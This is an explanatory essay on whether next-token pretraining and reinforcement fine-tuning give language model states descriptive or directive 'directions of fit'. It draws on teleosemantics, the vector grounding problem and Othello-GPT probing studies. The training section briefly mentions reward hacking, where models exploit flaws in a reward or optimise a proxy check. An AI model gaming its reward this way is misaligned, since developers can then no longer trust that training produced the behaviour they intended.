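# Whether next-token pretraining and reinforcement fine-tuning give language models different directions of fit

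## The claim, and how language models are trained

Philosophers use the term "direction of fit" for a difference between beliefs and desires. A belief is supposed to match the world and is at fault if it doesn't. With a desire, the world is supposed to come to match it, and until that happens the desire is only unsatisfied. Some philosophers and AI researchers have applied this distinction, or something close to it, to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first train a model to predict text, then adjust it using demonstrations, people's preferences or rewards for completed tasks. This sequence has led to the claim that learning to predict text gives a model's internal states at most the function of describing, and that the later training adds functions that concern the world beyond the text or direct what the model does.

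### Direction of fit and selected functions

The British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe gave the standard illustration in *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he puts in his basket. If neither makes a mistake, the two lists will match. Suppose both lists say "butter" but the basket contains margarine. The detective's record is wrong, and he can correct it by writing "margarine" instead. The shopper's list isn't wrong, so he has to fix his mistake by changing what is in the basket. "Direction of fit" is a later name for this difference, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

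Both lists are about butter, so the words on a list do not fix its direction of fit. The lists differ in purpose because someone wrote one as an instruction and the detective wrote the other as a record. A language model's internal states are patterns of numerical activity that an automatic process produces, mostly without any engineer knowing what they are. To say that such a state is supposed to serve as an instruction or as a record, one needs an account of functions that does not depend on anyone's intentions for that particular state.

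The usual candidate is the selected function, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains. On this account, a thing's function is the effect for which past selection favoured it or things of its type. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but they exist today because pumping helped past animals survive and reproduce. The thumping did not help, so pumping is the heart's function and thumping is a by-product. A damaged heart that cannot pump still has that function, which is why a doctor can call it defective.

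Selection can include processes other than evolution. The encyclopedia describes accounts on which learning or conditioning can confer functions, along with Justin Garson's proposal that it is enough for a process to keep some items and discard others, even if nothing copies the survivors. Without some such extension, the idea would hardly apply to neural networks, since training repeatedly changes one set of numbers and nothing in it reproduces.

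Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which what a state represents depends on functions like these. Much of its appeal is that it allows for error, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. If a state instead represented whatever causes it, and a small fox set off Joan's thought that there is a cat, the thought would mean "a cat or a small fox", and Joan could never be wrong. Functions can also account for both of Anscombe's lists. A state has a descriptive function if it is supposed to match how things are, so that a mismatch is an error in the state. It has a directive function if it is supposed to bring something about, so that a mismatch is a failure of execution. Philosophers disagree about which tests separate the two in cases less clear than the shopping example.

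### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. Developers collect a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. At each point in a document the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that does come next, using the loss

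L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and the sum runs over all positions. A model that gave the actual token a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of about 0.69 at that position, and one that gave it 0.01 incurs about 4.6. An algorithm then shifts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This repeats over trillions of tokens.

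The pretraining loss depends only on the text and the model's probabilities. If a document contains the false sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the model lowers its loss on that document by putting more probability on "Sydney". This is the main reason to think that pretraining selects only for matching text, although a model might still predict text best by keeping track of what the text is about.

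Pretraining produces a base model, which does not behave like an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, gives the example of someone who asks a base model for the capital of France and gets back a question about the capital of Germany. Quiz questions often come in lists, so a second question is a good continuation of the first.

Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark paper that documents one training pipeline, describes instruction tuning as using next-token-prediction loss. The formula above therefore still applies, with the response as the text to predict and the instruction as part of the preceding text. Because instruction tuning changes the data but keeps the same kind of score, it complicates any contrast between pretraining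 and all later training.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does change the score. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a review, sets out the steps. People first rank pairs of outputs. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. In the usual version it gives each output y a number r(y), and the predicted probability that people prefer output A to output B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model then writes outputs of its own, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so as to raise

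E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for drifting from the earlier model, π₀. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the output probabilities of the current model, π, have moved from those of π₀, and β sets how large the penalty is for a given movement. Without the penalty, training could push the model towards strange text that happens to score well. The review lists "reward hacking", the exploitation of flaws in the reward, among the failures documented even with a penalty.

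In RLHF, the text the model produces is given a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Unlike pretraining, which compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, RLHF has no stored text for the output to match. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular substitute for RLHF, falls somewhere between the two. It drops the reward model and trains on the preference pairs with a loss much like that of supervised learning.

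Human raters have also become less central than the name RLHF suggests. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek did not use conventional reward models for its 2026 flagship model. On tasks that are hard to check, the model being trained also acts as the judge, using written rubrics and a small set of human annotations.

Developers can use a task reward when a program can check the outcome. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model, its developers compared mathematical answers with known solutions and rewarded code only if it passed every test case. Other programs checked whether a response met formal constraints in the instruction. Such checks may measure a proxy for what the developers wanted, in which case, *What Broke & Why* warns, the model will optimise the proxy.

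Actual pipelines mix these training methods more than the textbook order suggests. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a recent example. The largest model in the family learned to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. Mid-training used the same objective on about 1.9 trillion more tokens of carefully chosen data, including records of AI agents working on tasks. The developers then used reinforcement learning to train five separate experts for domains such as search and tool use. Each expert acted in an environment, a verifier scored the outcome, and the update made successful behaviour more likely. The developers then merged the five experts into one model and fine-tuned it on demonstrations. The reinforcement learning took 4.7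 days, and the fine-tuning on demonstrations took 8.6.

This model trained on examples of purposeful action while it was still learning to predict text, and its last stage of training was imitation. DeepSeek-V4 departs further from the simple picture. Its developers trained experts with reward, then trained a single model to reproduce the experts' output probabilities on text that that model generated. In that last step, rewards affect the final model only through the experts.

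In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report spending about 47 days on pretraining and its extensions and about 9 on everything afterwards. They also released variants trained on task reward directly from the base model, with no instruction tuning or preference stage. These allow a fairly direct comparison of a text predictor before and after reward training, except that the base model had already seen instructions and reasoning traces during midtraining.

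### Two conditions for referring to the world

Much of the philosophical argument about these stages goes back to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023), which adapts an older puzzle from Stevan Harnad. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up one string of symbols after another without ever learning what any of them stands for. The same worry arises for a language model, which computes over vectors, or lists of numbers. If it has been trained only on text, its vectors may not be about dogs, uranium or anything else in the world.

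Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for a state to refer to something in the world. One is that the state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. They think language models can meet this condition fairly easily, because people who deal with the world wrote the training text, and those dealings affected what they wrote. This connection to the world is indirect, but so is most people's connection to enriched uranium.

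The other condition is that the state was selected for carrying that information. Smoke wasn't selected for anything, so it can't misrepresent. But evolution favoured certain cells in the visual cortex because they respond to edges, so these cells misrepresent when they fire at the edge of a triangle that is only an optical illusion.

Language models clearly undergo something like selection during training, but it is hard to tell whether this process ever selects states for their relation to things outside language. Coelho Mollo and Millière approach this question by distinguishing a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from its ultimate functions, the broader tasks it performs by predicting tokens. An ultimate function such as describing a real event accurately is world-involving, because success depends on how things are outside language, whereas success at predicting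 the next token depends only on the text.

The paper's history matters for reading its critics. Coelho Mollo and Millière posted the first version in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, revised it in June 2025, and published the final text in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* on 27 February 2026. In an earlier abstract, they single out models fine-tuned with RLHF as the ones that solve the problem. In the abstract of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), they say more broadly that language models can meet both conditions, even without images or a body.

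### Four propositions

Both conditions concern what a state is about. Neither settles which way the state fits, and the claim that fine-tuning changes a model's functions tends to run the two together. It contains four propositions:

1. Pretraining selects only for matching text.
2. The functions that pretraining gives are at most descriptive.
3. Fine-tuning gives world-involving functions.
4. Training on reward gives directive functions.

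Propositions (1) and (3) are about subject matter, (2) and (4) about direction. Set against the stages of training, they come out as follows.

| Stage | What determines the score | Subject matter, on the claim | Direction, on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Probability given to the next token of existing text | Text only (1) | At most descriptive (2) |
| Instruction tuning | Probability given to the next token of a demonstration | The world, where following the instruction depends on it (3) | Not settled: fine-tuning, but with the pretraining loss and no reward |
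| RLHF | A prediction of which outputs people prefer | The world, where people prefer accurate or useful answers (3) | Directive functions added (4) |
| Task reward | A check on the outcome | The world, where the check depends on something outside language (3) | Directive functions added (4) |

It is possible to accept some of these propositions and reject others. Suppose a checker rewards a model for answering in exactly three bullet points. If (4) is right, some state inside the model may acquire the function of producing three bullet points, and that function would be directive even though it concerns only text. Someone could also reject (1), holding that pretraining produces states about the world, and still accept (2) on the grounds that all those states merely describe the world. Evidence that a model represents the world therefore does not settle which direction of fit its states have.

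Coelho Mollo and Millière defend (3) and partly reject (1). In a summary written for the Brains Blog after publication, they call the appeal to fine-tuning their "most straightforward" argument, which is that when training favours accurate answers, it keeps the states that carry the information needed to give them. They argue "more tentatively" that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough, most plausibly in tightly constrained domains such as board games. Their paper is mainly about accuracy, and so about description. They come closest to (4) when they discuss recent robotic systems that learn from images, language and bodily movements together. They write that training selects some of these systems' internal states for helping to choose actions that "make the world come out a certain way".

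Other writers disagree about how far the argument reaches. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) endorses the selection condition for language models in general because their training methods satisfy it. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that fine-tuning, a comparatively marginal procedure, could determine whether a model's states are about anything. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) accepts something close to (1), because it holds that pretrained models' states represent statistics about which words occur together, but it rejects (3). It accepts that fine-tuning changes what the states are about, but holds that they are then about what people believe rather than the world itself. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, holds that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved.

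Propositions (2) and (4) have a different origin. AI researchers have drawn the contrast in direction informally, in forum posts. A base model's success in training depended entirely on fitting its data, so its states look belief-like, whereas a chatbot's refusals and stylistic tendencies look more like desires. Patrick Butlin's philosophical work on reinforcement learning suggests a more principled version, in which directive content comes from reward. Proponents of the informal contrast have noticed a difficulty with it. A chatbot's refusal to discuss a topic would look the same whether it came from a state that works like a desire for the assistant to avoid the topic or from one that works like a firm expectation that the assistant never discusses it.

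## What makes a function descriptive or directive

The chatbot's refusal is hard to classify because a desire-like state and a belief-like state can produce the same words. Philosophers who study simpler systems, such as a hen calling its chicks or a rat finding its way to food, can't classify states from behaviour alone either. They ask what a state contributes when the system succeeds, and why evolution or learning kept it. They mostly agree about beliefs and desires, but disagree about whether a state that always produces the same behaviour can direct anything.

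### Effects and background conditions

In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Ruth Millikan (1995) defines directive representations in terms of "proper functions", her version of selected functions. A representation is directive when one of its proper functions is to guide the mechanisms that use it, so that they bring about its satisfaction condition. Her example is a blueprint, which performs this function when builders put a wall where the blueprint shows one.

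She defines a descriptive representation by its truth condition, which is whatever must hold for the user's normal response to the representation to fulfil the user's own functions. Suppose someone who wants to stay dry believes that there is an umbrella in the hall cupboard. The belief leads them to look in the cupboard but doesn't put an umbrella there, so looking helps them stay dry only if the umbrella is already there.

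Neither definition requires frequent success. Millikan allows that the great majority of desires may go unsatisfied, and that some, such as the desire to square the circle, cannot be satisfied. The eyeblink reflex may fire uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye, but natural selection preserved it because of those few successes. A state's success rate is therefore weak evidence about its function, which depends on whether its successes explain why the state, or the mechanism that produces it, exists.

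Some representations meet both definitions. Millikan calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. For example, when a hen finds food she calls, and her chicks come. Evolution favoured the call because it brings chicks to food, so its directive content is something like "come here and eat". Coming does the chicks good only if there is food, so the call also has the descriptive content "there is food here". Millikan assumes that the call makes a chick come directly, without the chick first forming a belief about food, consulting a desire to eat and working out what to do.

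The hen's call describes one thing and directs another. Millikan suggests that in a human intention the two contents are the same. If someone intends to be in Leeds on Friday, the intention guides them in getting there, and they can also treat being in Leeds that day as a fact when they make other plans.

Millikan regards these two-way representations as more primitive than pure descriptions or pure directives. Stored facts and goals are useful to an animal only if it has both and can combine them. If Millikan is right, a defender of proposition (2), which says that pretraining gives at most descriptive functions, has to explain what in the model uses these descriptions and for what purpose.

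Marc Artiga has argued that Millikan's account makes every representation directive. He reasons that any description must lead its user to do one of a list of things, however long, so its function could be to make the user do something on that list. If this argument worked, (2) would be false for trivial reasons.

### What explains success

Nicholas Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, answers Artiga by tying content to explanation. The fact that an animal did one of fifty things doesn't explain why it reliably does any particular one of them, or why learning preserved that one. Shea therefore sees no reason to treat the whole list as the content of a directive.

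His own account starts from "task functions". These are outcomes that a system produces robustly and that evolution, learning from feedback or the survival of the organism has stabilised. Take a component R that carries information about a condition C. Slightly simplified, Shea's definitions are:

- R has the directive content "produce C" if R's producing C helps to explain how the system performs its task functions.
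- R has the descriptive content "C obtains" if the fact that C obtains when R is active helps to explain this, by a route that does not depend on R's producing C.

Shea also requires the explanation to be "unmediated", meaning that R's connection with C must itself provide the explanation, rather than merely accompany another connection that does.

The proviso in the second definition stops directives from automatically counting as descriptions. A rat's state for getting sugar makes the rat more likely to get sugar, and getting sugar explains why learning kept the state. Without the proviso, the same state would also count as describing the rat as having sugar.

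A simpler rule, that inputs cause descriptive states and directive states cause outputs, often gives the right answer, but Shea does not accept it as a definition. Suppose that certain cells in a frog's eye respond to patches of light that attract flies, so the cells fire before any fly arrives. The cells could still represent the location of flies, because the flies explain why snapping there benefits the frog.

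Shea's most useful example is a motor command to hold the right arm out. The command causes the arm to go up, and it has this role because the movement is useful, so it is directive. Raising the arm also shifts the body's balance, so other parts of the motor system tense muscles in the legs and pelvis before any sensation from the arm could reach them. These parts use the command as a sign that the arm will soon be up, so for them it is descriptive.

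Shea argues that this second role is descriptive because the balancing would work just as well if the signal had no part in raising the arm and merely detected some other sign that the arm was going up. The signal could not keep its directive role after such a change, because there would be no point in issuing the command if the arm were already up.

Some philosophers hold that a state has directive content only if the system can also detect when it has reached the goal and then stops pursuing it. Shea regards this as an extra level of sophistication, since the system would need a second, descriptive state to compare with the first. If Shea is right, a language model could have directive states without any internal check on whether it had reached the goal.

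### Triggers and directive representations

So far, a directive function has meant a function of bringing something about. The heart also has such a function, but hardly anyone thinks a heartbeat represents an instruction to the blood. Proposition (4), that training on reward gives directive functions, is too easy to satisfy unless something else distinguishes directive representations from hearts.

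The philosopher William Ramsey asked what a state has to do in a system to count as a representation, a question known as the job description challenge. Most answers concern states that carry information about the world. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) tries to answer the question for directive states, by which she means any states that shape what a system does.

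Ward calls a state that reliably brings about one specific behaviour a trigger. Examples are the heart's contraction and the firing of a spinal motoneuron, a nerve cell whose signals make a muscle contract. She thinks it would add nothing to say that the firing also represents the command "contract".

She contrasts these with a state in the premotor cortex, a brain area involved in preparing movements, that leads a monkey to grasp an object. The same state can lead to different finger combinations and arm paths, depending on where the hand starts and whether the object is slippery or awkwardly shaped. A person's intention to get the last ingredient for dinner is even more flexible, since they might go to a shop, a neighbour or their own garden.

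Ward counts a directive state as a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and could do so through different behaviours. "Specific" means, roughly, that small changes in the state make small changes in the outcome. Some states of the cerebellum keep a person balanced while throwing a ball, but these states do the same during many other actions, so they don't represent throwing. The state only has to be capable of working through different behaviours, so a grasping state that has always used the same fingers still meets this requirement if it would have used others after an injury.

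She sets the bar here because talk of content should explain something. The causal chain from nerve to muscle already explains the contraction in the motoneuron case. In the premotor case, the fact that the different movements are all ways of grasping explains how the monkey reliably gets hold of the object when conditions change. Ward sees a parallel with perception, where a descriptive representation can stay constant while the stimulation varies. For example, people see a friend walking away as staying the same size, although the image on the retina shrinks. A directive representation can similarly secure a constant outcome through varying behaviour.

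One objection is that anyone can find different behaviours by looking closely enough. A motoneuron releases its chemical signal at many points on the muscle, and various combinations of those points could make the muscle contract. A heart can pump at 80 or 90 beats a minute. If these count as different behaviours, then the triggers for the muscle and the heart both count as representations.

Ward offers two replies. First, the purpose of an explanation might determine how finely to divide behaviour, and physiologists rarely care which junctions released the signal. But then a state could be a representation for one purpose and not for another. Second, two behaviours might count as different only if the system that uses the state treats them differently. Ward admits that this second reply could turn out to be circular, and does not develop it.

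The objection makes Ward's test hard to apply to language models, because two refusals can differ in every word. If they count as different behaviours, almost any state that causes a refusal has the required flexibility, but if they count as the same behaviour, the state may be only a trigger. The test gives a definite answer only after someone has chosen how finely to distinguish behaviours, and they need a reason for that choice that doesn't depend on the answer they want.

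Patrick Butlin's "Directive Content" (2021) emphasizes the systems that use a representation. In a passage that Ward quotes, Butlin writes that directive representations "tell the systems that consume them what to do" and can be satisfied or unsatisfied. Descriptive representations can be true or false. A red railway signal, for example, is directive. If a driver goes past it, the signal is unsatisfied, but it isn't false.

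Ward counts Butlin among several philosophers who hold that a representation is more directive the more tightly it is connected to behaviour. Part of this tradition goes back to David Lewis's models of signalling, in which a sender observes the world and a receiver acts on the sender's signal. The signal works as a command if the receiver always responds in the same way, and more like a report if the receiver deliberates about what to do. This tradition looks like the opposite of Ward's view, since she requires a loose connection with behaviour.

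She answers that these philosophers assume the signal is a representation and ask only which kind. A tight connection can't be enough to make something a representation, because then the heart's activity would count as a command to the blood. She also suggests that the two views can be reconciled if the tight connection is with a more distant outcome and the loose one is with the particular movements that lead to it. The premotor state would then be tightly connected to grasping and loosely connected to any one finger movement.

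Ward's disagreement with Shea is harder to resolve. Carolyn Price proposed a requirement similar to Ward's, and Shea objects that it could leave the motor programs that drive individual movements without content, although they play an important part in explaining behaviour. Ward accepts that her view would rule out many of the contents that neuroscientists ascribe, but she thinks they ascribe too many.

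Proposition (4) therefore has a weaker and a stronger reading. The weaker reading requires only that training select a state because it produces some outcome, so a state that always produced the same phrase could qualify. The stronger reading also requires Ward's flexibility, meaning that the state could reach the outcome by other means if the usual ones were blocked. The comparison with desires depends mainly on the stronger reading, which evidence for the weaker one would not establish.

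### Training changes only the model

It is puzzling how any kind of training could give a state a directive function. The AI researcher Abram Demski, in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, takes the meaning of something to be what it "has been optimized to reflect". Demski uses this to explain why a map is about a territory and not the other way round. An accurate map and its territory carry equal information about each other, but the mapmaker adjusts the map to fit the territory. The idea extends naturally to plans, where a builder moves a wall to match a drawing.

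Training a language model always resembles mapmaking in this respect, because the algorithm changes only the model's parameters. This holds for pretraining and also for reinforcement learning, where a low reward leads to a change in the model rather than in the test it failed. If direction of fit depended on which side training adjusts, every state in every language model would be descriptive, and (4) would be false whatever the reward.

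The argument would wrongly imply that a thermometer and a thermostat have the same direction of fit. A factory calibrates a thermometer by adjusting it until its reading matches a known temperature, and a thermostat by adjusting its dial until rooms settle at the temperature on the dial. Both calibrations change only the device. In use, however, the thermometer's reading is supposed to match the room's temperature, whereas the thermostat is supposed to bring the room to its setting.

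In the factory example, people's intentions supply the functions, but evolution produces functions without intentions. Natural selection changed hens and chicks over many generations without putting any food in front of them. It still favoured a call that makes chicks move, which is why the call has a directive function.

The solution is to separate what training adjusts, which is always the model, from what a state was selected to change when the model runs. The state might have been selected to change a sentence, a file or a person's opinion, or it might have no such effect and serve only as a record. Suppose training rewards an AI agent for deleting a file. The resulting update changes only the model's parameters, but it changes them in that way because the file was deleted.

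Pretraining differs here because the next token in a document stays the same whatever the model predicts. A state can therefore lower the loss by changing the model's prediction, but not by changing the token. Deciding whether changing the prediction counts as directing anything takes an argument beyond the puzzle about adjustment.

Demski also distinguishes two senses of "optimised". Something is historically optimised if an optimiser shaped it, and structurally optimised if its present structure is what one would expect from optimisation, whatever its origin. Philosophers use the example of Swampman, a perfectly formed human who comes together by chance in a swamp. Swampman's thoughts are structurally but not historically optimised. Demski treats these as two useful notions to choose between. Selected functions require historical optimisation, so a language model can have them only if gradient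 descent, the algorithm that adjusts its parameters, counts as a kind of selection.

### Subject matter and direction vary independently

A state can have any of the four combinations of subject matter and direction of fit. The examples in the table are hypothetical states of a language model.

| What the state is about | It describes | It directs |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The passage contains a quotation mark that nothing has closed yet | Write the reply in French |
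| The world outside language | Canberra is the capital of Australia | Get the company's server running again |

A reader can tell from the text alone whether a model has answered in French or in three bullet points, but to find out whether a server is running, someone has to check the server, even if the model can restart it only by writing a command.

A representation's direction of fit can change while its subject matter stays the same. Place cells in a rat's hippocampus become active when the rat is in particular locations, so a cell that responds to the rat's present position has the content "I am at this location". Shea asks us to suppose that, once the rat has planned a route, the cell for the next location becomes active as a target, and the rat moves to reduce the difference between the target and the cell for its current location. When a cell is used as a target, its content is "move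 to this location". Shea offers this as an illustration and doesn't claim that rats are known to work this way.

Shea finds firmer support in experiments on conditioning. If a light has repeatedly come on just before food arrives, a rat will learn to do things that turn on the light, even if no food follows while it is learning to do them. Shea takes this as strong evidence that a state that used to describe the light as being on has come to direct the rat to turn it on. This is an encouraging precedent for the claim about language models because it shows how later learning could add a directive role to a state that earlier learning had made descriptive, though it doesn't show that fine-tuning does this.

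A two-way representation can also describe one kind of thing and direct another. For example, a state might become active when a user reports chest pain and make the model advise calling an ambulance. This state may describe the user's condition but direct only what the model writes. That may be the case if training kept the state because raters liked the advice. If training kept it because users went on to call ambulances, its directive function extends to what users do.

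If a researcher alters a model's state and the output changes, this shows that the state affects behaviour. It doesn't establish the state's direction of fit, because beliefs affect behaviour too. To establish that, the researcher also needs to know how the effect contributes to success and why training kept the state.

For a state in a language model and some condition C, the tests are as follows.

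1. Subject matter: does C concern only text, or something outside language?
2. Use: what did training favour the state for doing when the model runs? That training adjusts only the model is not evidence for either direction.
3. Millikan: did training keep the state because it led the parts of the model that use it to bring C about (directive), or because those parts succeed in using it only when C holds (descriptive)? If both are true, the state is a two-way representation.
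4. Shea: would the state contribute to success in the same way if it merely detected C and had no part in producing it? If so, it is descriptive. If it contributes by producing C, and would be pointless where C already held, it is directive.
5. Butlin: when C does not hold, is the state false, or has the part of the model that uses it not done what the state requires?
6. Ward: could the state bring C about through different behaviours if circumstances changed, given a level of detail chosen in advance? If not, it is at most a trigger.

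## Whether predicting text selects for states about the world

The simplest argument for proposition (1), that pretraining selects only for matching text, is that the loss depends only on how well the model predicts text. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it and people go on writing that the capital is Warsaw. A model that completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would then be wrong about Poland, but it would still correctly predict what people write, and further training on their text would reinforce its answer.

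In "Sharing Our Concepts with Machines" (2021), Patrick Butlin argues that what a system's internal states can represent depends on the system's function. Those states get their own functions by helping the system do its job. Butlin's main example is a future chatbot for medical triage, whose job is to work out what is wrong with a user and recommend what to do. It would do this badly if it recorded a rash that the user didn't have, so some of its states would represent rashes and skin, even though it deals with them only through text. The job of GPT-3, a base model from 2020, is to produce probable continuations of text. Butlin thinks it needs to represent the words "skin" and "rash" and how people use them to do this, but not skin or rashes.

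GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test correctly, which one reply takes as clear evidence that it knows things about the world. Butlin answers that a model could get these answers from word sequences alone, because likely sequences correlate with facts, and that GPT-3 can be expected to repeat common misconceptions. Butlin also distinguishes the function that shaped a thing from uses people find for it later. On this distinction, using GPT-3 as an encyclopedia doesn't give it the function of stating facts, because that use played no part in its training.

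The point about later uses holds on any theory of selected functions, but the point about misconceptions is weaker, because repeating a common error lowers the loss whether or not the model also keeps a record of the truth. Williams describes how a model with such a record might predict a text by someone who knows little geography. It would start from the actual capitals and then shift its prediction away from them.

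What training optimises also need not be what a model's internal states represent. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet nobody thinks that edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex represent numbers of descendants. Similarly, pretraining could keep a state that lowers the loss by carrying information about something the text describes. Butlin accepts that inferences from a system's task to the contents of its states are uncertain, and that one could imagine a next-word predictor that worked in a much more human way.

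In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant argues for a different reason that language models represent only text. Ruyant treats a language model as a scientific model, comparable to a city map, and holds that norms of appropriate use determine what such models represent. A map of Lisbon represents Lisbon even if someone tries to use it to find their way around Brussels. By this standard, a language model represents a class of appropriate texts, which its makers construct. This claim is about the whole model as a tool for its users, so a state inside the model could still have the function of tracking a rash or a capital city.

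### The argument from pretraining

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pretraining does sometimes produce states with functions of this kind. They accept that a base model's proximate function, predicting the next token, lies wholly within text. Their argument concerns the ultimate functions that states might acquire by contributing to prediction, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Training keeps the internal states that help the model predict the next token.
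2. People can describe a single state of affairs in a great many ways, so there are far more descriptions than states of affairs.
3. A model can predict these descriptions by memorising sequences of words, or by tracking the hidden causes that produced them. Tracking the causes takes fewer parameters, and the saving grows with the number of descriptions per state of affairs.
4. Pretraining therefore favours states that track the hidden causes.
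5. Because training kept these states for tracking the causes, tracking them is one of their functions.

Suppose a collection of texts gives the capitals of 200 countries, each in 50 different sentence patterns. A model that memorised every sentence would store 10,000 items, but one that stored each pairing of country and capital once, and each pattern once, would need only 250. Coelho Mollo and Millière support this argument with a result by Delétang and colleagues, who showed that minimising the prediction loss is mathematically equivalent to compressing the text as efficiently as possible. If a process with a few hidden variables produced the text, the most compact description of the text will tend to use those variables.

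Few people would deny that training keeps states that help with prediction, or that there are many ways to say the same thing. The argument depends much more on what counts as a hidden cause. In the example, the 200 pairings could link countries with cities, but they could equally link names, such as "France" with "Paris". Both versions save the same number of parameters, so the saving is a reason not to memorise whole sentences, but not a reason to represent countries rather than their names.

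Text also has many causes besides the facts it describes. What someone writes about Poland depends on what they believe about it and what they want readers to think. When a writer's belief differs from the facts, the belief predicts the next token better than the facts do.

Even if a state tracks a fact and is useful for prediction, it doesn't follow that the state was selected for tracking the world, and the argument depends mostly on this further step. Shea requires that the explanation of a model's success be unmediated. The fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland helps a model only because it has led people to write certain sentences. A critic can therefore say that the sentences explain the model's success, and that the fact is connected with success only through them.

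A defender of the argument from pretraining can reply that the sentences may have little in common except what they imply about Poland. One mentions talks with "the Polish government in Warsaw", another describes a diplomat's journey to the capital, and a third gives a train timetable. If one state helps the model predict all of them, a description of that state's function in terms of text would be a long list with an entry for each context. Such a list would explain the model's success no better than the lists that Shea rejects as the content of directives. If this reply works, the argument is strongest where one state helps in many different contexts and no simple regularity in the text would explain the model's success equally well.

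Open-ended text rarely gives such a clear learning signal, so Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict their claim to limited domains. They also suggest that a model can acquire functions while processing examples in a prompt, which would be a different kind of selection.

### Othello-GPT

Their main evidence comes from a small network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of the discs already on the board, which may have changed several times.

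In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves. Each of its 60 tokens stands for a square, so the lists leave out whose turn it was and which discs changed colour. They trained one version on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games in which a program made random legal moves.

Before training, the network's most probable move was illegal 93.29% of the time. This fell to 0.01% after training on random games and to 5.17% after training on championship games. To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained a copy on random games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. The copy's error rate was only 0.02% on games it could not have seen.

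To test whether the network represented the board, the researchers trained probes, which are separate classifiers that learn to read some fact from a network's internal activity. The probes classified each square as empty, black or white. At the best layer, nonlinear probes misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for a network with random parameters. Simpler linear probes misclassified at least 20% at every layer.

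A successful probe is not enough to show that the network has a state for the board. *Before the Choice* (2026) lists other possible explanations, including that the probe itself has learned to reconstruct the answer. A network can also contain information that it doesn't use. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), even a one-layer Othello network encodes the board, but only deeper networks use that encoding to make predictions.

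Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the network's activity, without changing the list of moves, until the probe gave a different state for one square. If the altered position had, say, eight legal moves, they compared these with the network's eight most probable moves, and counted the illegal moves among the network's eight and the legal moves missing from them. Across 1,000 positions, the adjustment reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. Across another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. These results show that the network uses its record of the board to predict moves, even for positions unlike any in its training.

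In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same network and found that it uses a simpler code, recording whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with only about 75% for black and white. Adding a vector to the network's activity was now enough to change a disc's recorded owner. The predictions then contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the change. Erasing a disc in the same way left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73.

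They also found signs that the network can predict moves without the full board. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes identified every legal move in an earlier layer than the one where it got the whole board right, and this became more common as the game went on. Simpler rules may be enough when few empty squares are left. But even in these end games, changing the internal board still altered the predictions as expected, with only 0.112 errors on average.

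Later studies extended the result to other games and models. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) reports that a model trained on real chess games also represents the board internally, and that changing this representation changes the model's play. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello. After training on the full set of random games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, but error rates rose to 2.8–6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row.

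Yuan and Søgaard also closely aligned the internal states of different models, in some cases with 99% accuracy, and they regard this as stronger evidence for an internal board than probes provide. It may be weaker evidence of what the states are about, because models that had all learned the same regularities in lists of moves would also align with one another.

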